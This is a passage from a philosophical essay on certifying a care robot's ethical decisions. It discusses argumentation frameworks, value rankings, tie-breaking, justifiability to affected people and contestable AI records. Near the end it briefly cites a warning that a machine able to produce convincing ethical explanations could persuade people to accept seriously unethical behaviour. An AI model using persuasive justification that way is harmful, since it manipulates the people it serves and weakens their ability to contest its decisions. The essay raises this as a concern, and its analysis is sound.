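| 0 | Tie | Tie |

A bound of 0 would respect the patient's refusal, but the robot would rank warning her and doing nothing equally, even when missing a dose could kill her. Reviewers who find this intolerable might settle on −1, or decide that they had been too sure about pressure. They might also conclude that the scores should distinguish a dangerous missed dose from a trivial one. The program makes these consequences hard to ignore. Cave and colleagues report that Susan Leigh Anderson makes the same point about moral theories in general, arguing that writing them in a form a machine can compute would force philosophers to face their implications.

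The usual objection to reflective equilibrium is that beliefs can fit together and still be false. People with cruel intuitions could find cruel principles to match and feel no need to revise either. An earlier version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry describes an alternative that treats some intuitive judgments as foundations, though still open to revision. The judgment that it is wrong to humiliate a helpless patient would then count against a principle that allowed it, even if everything else fitted together.

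This is an improvement only if someone in the discussion has the intuition. A more practical remedy is to include people who would have to live under the principle, and to test it on cases chosen by people who did not write it. An order that survives this process has real evidence in its favour. That evidence consists entirely of moral argument, and the program's calculations are useful only because people are prepared to judge the results.

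### When no argument wins

Formal methods are most useful for premises 1 and 5. They can show that a stored record reproduces the decision, that the program applies the acceptance rule as defined, and that the rule never accepts two incompatible actions in one extension, or does so only in situations the designers can list. They can also reveal any circular preferences. For premises 3 and 4, they can only work out the consequences of a moral view that someone must defend by other means.

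Part of premise 5 is also moral. Suppose health is more important than autonomy, dignity and trust individually. Warning a patient protects their health, but three arguments oppose it, one from each of the other values. A value-based framework assesses each attack separately, and each fails because its value ranks below health. The argument for warning therefore wins, even if the three objections together ought to outweigh it. The conclusion could thus be wrong even if the inputs, considerations and ranking are all correct.

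Designers can fix this by entering the combined objection as an argument with its own place in the order. They can also use a formula that adds up the strength of arguments, although it may count one reason twice. Logicians can prove how each option behaves, but whether several lesser reasons should ever add up to defeat a greater one is a moral question, which the designers answer when they choose a rule.

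The rule is hardest to apply when the arguments are evenly matched. Suppose two patients fall at the same moment and the robot can reach only one. The argument for helping each patient attacks the argument for helping the other, and both appeal to safety, so no value order can decide between them. The robot goes to the nearer room, although the grounded extension is empty and the two preferred extensions each support helping a different patient.

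If premise 5 is about sceptical acceptance, it does not apply, because neither action is accepted in every extension. If it is about credulous acceptance, both actions count as right. This makes sense if "right" means permissible, but not if it means required. A certifier who reports that the robot "acted rightly" here should add that going to the other room would also have been right.

People disagree about what such a tie means. Value monists, as Cave and colleagues describe them, hold that there is always a fact about how to act or which outcome is best, so all possible actions can be ranked in a single order. A monist would suspect that the record is missing something, perhaps that one patient hit her head. Value pluralists hold that there are many values, some of which cannot be measured against each other, and many pluralists accept that some dilemmas have no resolution. For these pluralists,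 the record could be complete despite the tie.

The record alone won't settle this dispute, but it should at least show that the arguments did not determine the choice, and what did. Tie-breaking rules matter because a manufacturer may install the same one everywhere. If the robots always go to the nearer room, patients at the far end of every corridor will always wait, although each decision was permissible when it was made. Bench-Capon and Modgil raise a related concern that giving every agent the same value order would impose the designer's view of morality, and they suggest that some diversity may be useful.

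### Justifiable to whom?

Some philosophers hold that being right is the same thing as being justifiable to others. Henselmans and colleagues trace related ideas about the legitimacy of institutions and norms through Jürgen Habermas, T. M. Scanlon and Rainer Forst, and the standard of reasonable rejection in Porter and colleagues' assurance pattern is also related. If this view is correct, the difference between a justified action and a right one might seem to disappear, which would remove most of the certifier's problem.

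The gap between a sound record and a right action remains, because the robot's justification is not addressed to anyone. Habermas distinguishes solitary reasoning from justification addressed to the people affected, who can contest it. When a framework accepts the argument for warning, the argument has survived the objections in the robot's program, but the patient has had no chance to add her own.

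A machine could try to predict what she would say. Henselmans and colleagues describe a 2026 proposal by Levine and colleagues that AI systems should model the counterarguments of affected people in advance. They regard this as a "soft" version of Habermas's programme, because Habermas requires an actual discussion. They also cite evidence that language models' simulations of such people still fall short of standards for deliberation and representation on contested questions. A predicted objection is much better than none, but a model that represents elderly patients as grateful and easily confused will produce mild objections that it can answer.

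Moral realists, in the sense relevant here, believe that moral claims can be true or false regardless of what anyone accepts. For them, an action could be justified to everybody concerned and still be wrong. For example, if the robot in a home announced each refused tablet over a loudspeaker, a realist could say this was wrong even if the patients, their families and the staff had all got used to it and nobody objected.

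Someone who equates rightness with actual agreement would find it hard to disagree with the home. A follower of Scanlon would not, because patients could reasonably reject the practice even though none of them has. The realist and the follower of Scanlon therefore reach the same verdict here for different reasons, and both would tell a certifier to look for objections that nobody has yet raised. They would disagree once every reasonable objection had an adequate answer. The follower of Scanlon would then have nothing left to check, whereas the realist would say that everyone, including the reasonable people, might still be mistaken.

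### Records that people can contest

Certifiers do not always need an agent's reasons. Cave and colleagues compare two medical systems. One recommends patients for a specific cancer treatment, and a hospital can judge it by whether fewer patients die or suffer from untreated tumours or unnecessary treatment. The other manages every treatment decision in the hospital, including which groups of patients get priority. No set of outcomes would show that its priorities were acceptable to everyone, so trust in it must depend partly on the reasons it can give.

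Some researchers want systems to give reasons so that people can dispute them. In *Contestable AI needs Computational Argumentation*, Leofante, Ayoobi and colleagues (2024) note that OECD guidelines and European data protection law call for people to be able to contest automated decisions, but most current methods neglect this. They argue that a contestable system must develop its explanations through exchanges with people or other machines, and revise how it makes decisions when a challenge succeeds. They consider computational argumentation ideal for this. This is a position paper, and it gives no evidence that people would use such systems well.

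On this view, an audit trail can be valuable even if the certifier cannot establish all five premises, as long as someone who might know more than the certifier can use it to challenge each one. The challenges below are invented.

| What someone disputes | Who might notice | The challenge | What should follow |
|---|---|---|---|
| The record | An engineer | The stated reason is not the rule that the program used | Repair the log and review earlier entries |
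| An input | A nurse | The dispenser held the wrong drug | Correct the input and check other patients' tablets |
| An omission | The patient | Yesterday's tablet made her sick | Add an input, and ask ethicists and patients what it counts against |
| A priority | A patients' council | Threatening to report people is worse than a late tablet | Revise the scores or clauses and assess the robot again |
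| The acceptance rule | A relative | The far rooms always lose a tie | Change how the robot breaks ties |

This seems the most useful way to think about the care robot's record. Only the patient knows why she refused, and she can say so without a theory of ethics. Designers would have to make that easy for her, though. A table of clause numbers will not help someone who is eighty-five and feeling ill, and she may not complain to a machine that has just offered to report her. Nurses or independent advocates could read the record for such patients.

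The system also needs a sensible way to respond to challenges. Henselmans and colleagues draw on the argumentation theorists Douglas Walton and Erik Krabbe, who hold that discussion becomes pointless if one side evades every commitment or never gives way. A robot that dropped its warning whenever a patient objected would leave some patients in danger. A robot that answered every objection fluently might be worse. Cave and colleagues warn that a machine that can produce convincing ethical explanations could be used to persuade people to accept seriously unethical behaviour. Someone other than the machine therefore has to judge whether a challenge has succeeded.

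If an aircraft decides to land in a family's field, the landing could kill them before they can contest the decision. For decisions like that, the arguments about omissions and priorities have to take place before anyone uses the system, with people who can speak for those it might hurt.

Other objections concern decisions the machine never made. Brundage argues that solving machine ethics as a technical problem would not be enough to ensure good results for society. A care home could buy a robot that handles every refusal well and then dismiss its night nurse. A relative who objected to the dismissal would find nothing to contest in the robot's records, because the managers made that decision and the records do not contain their reasons.
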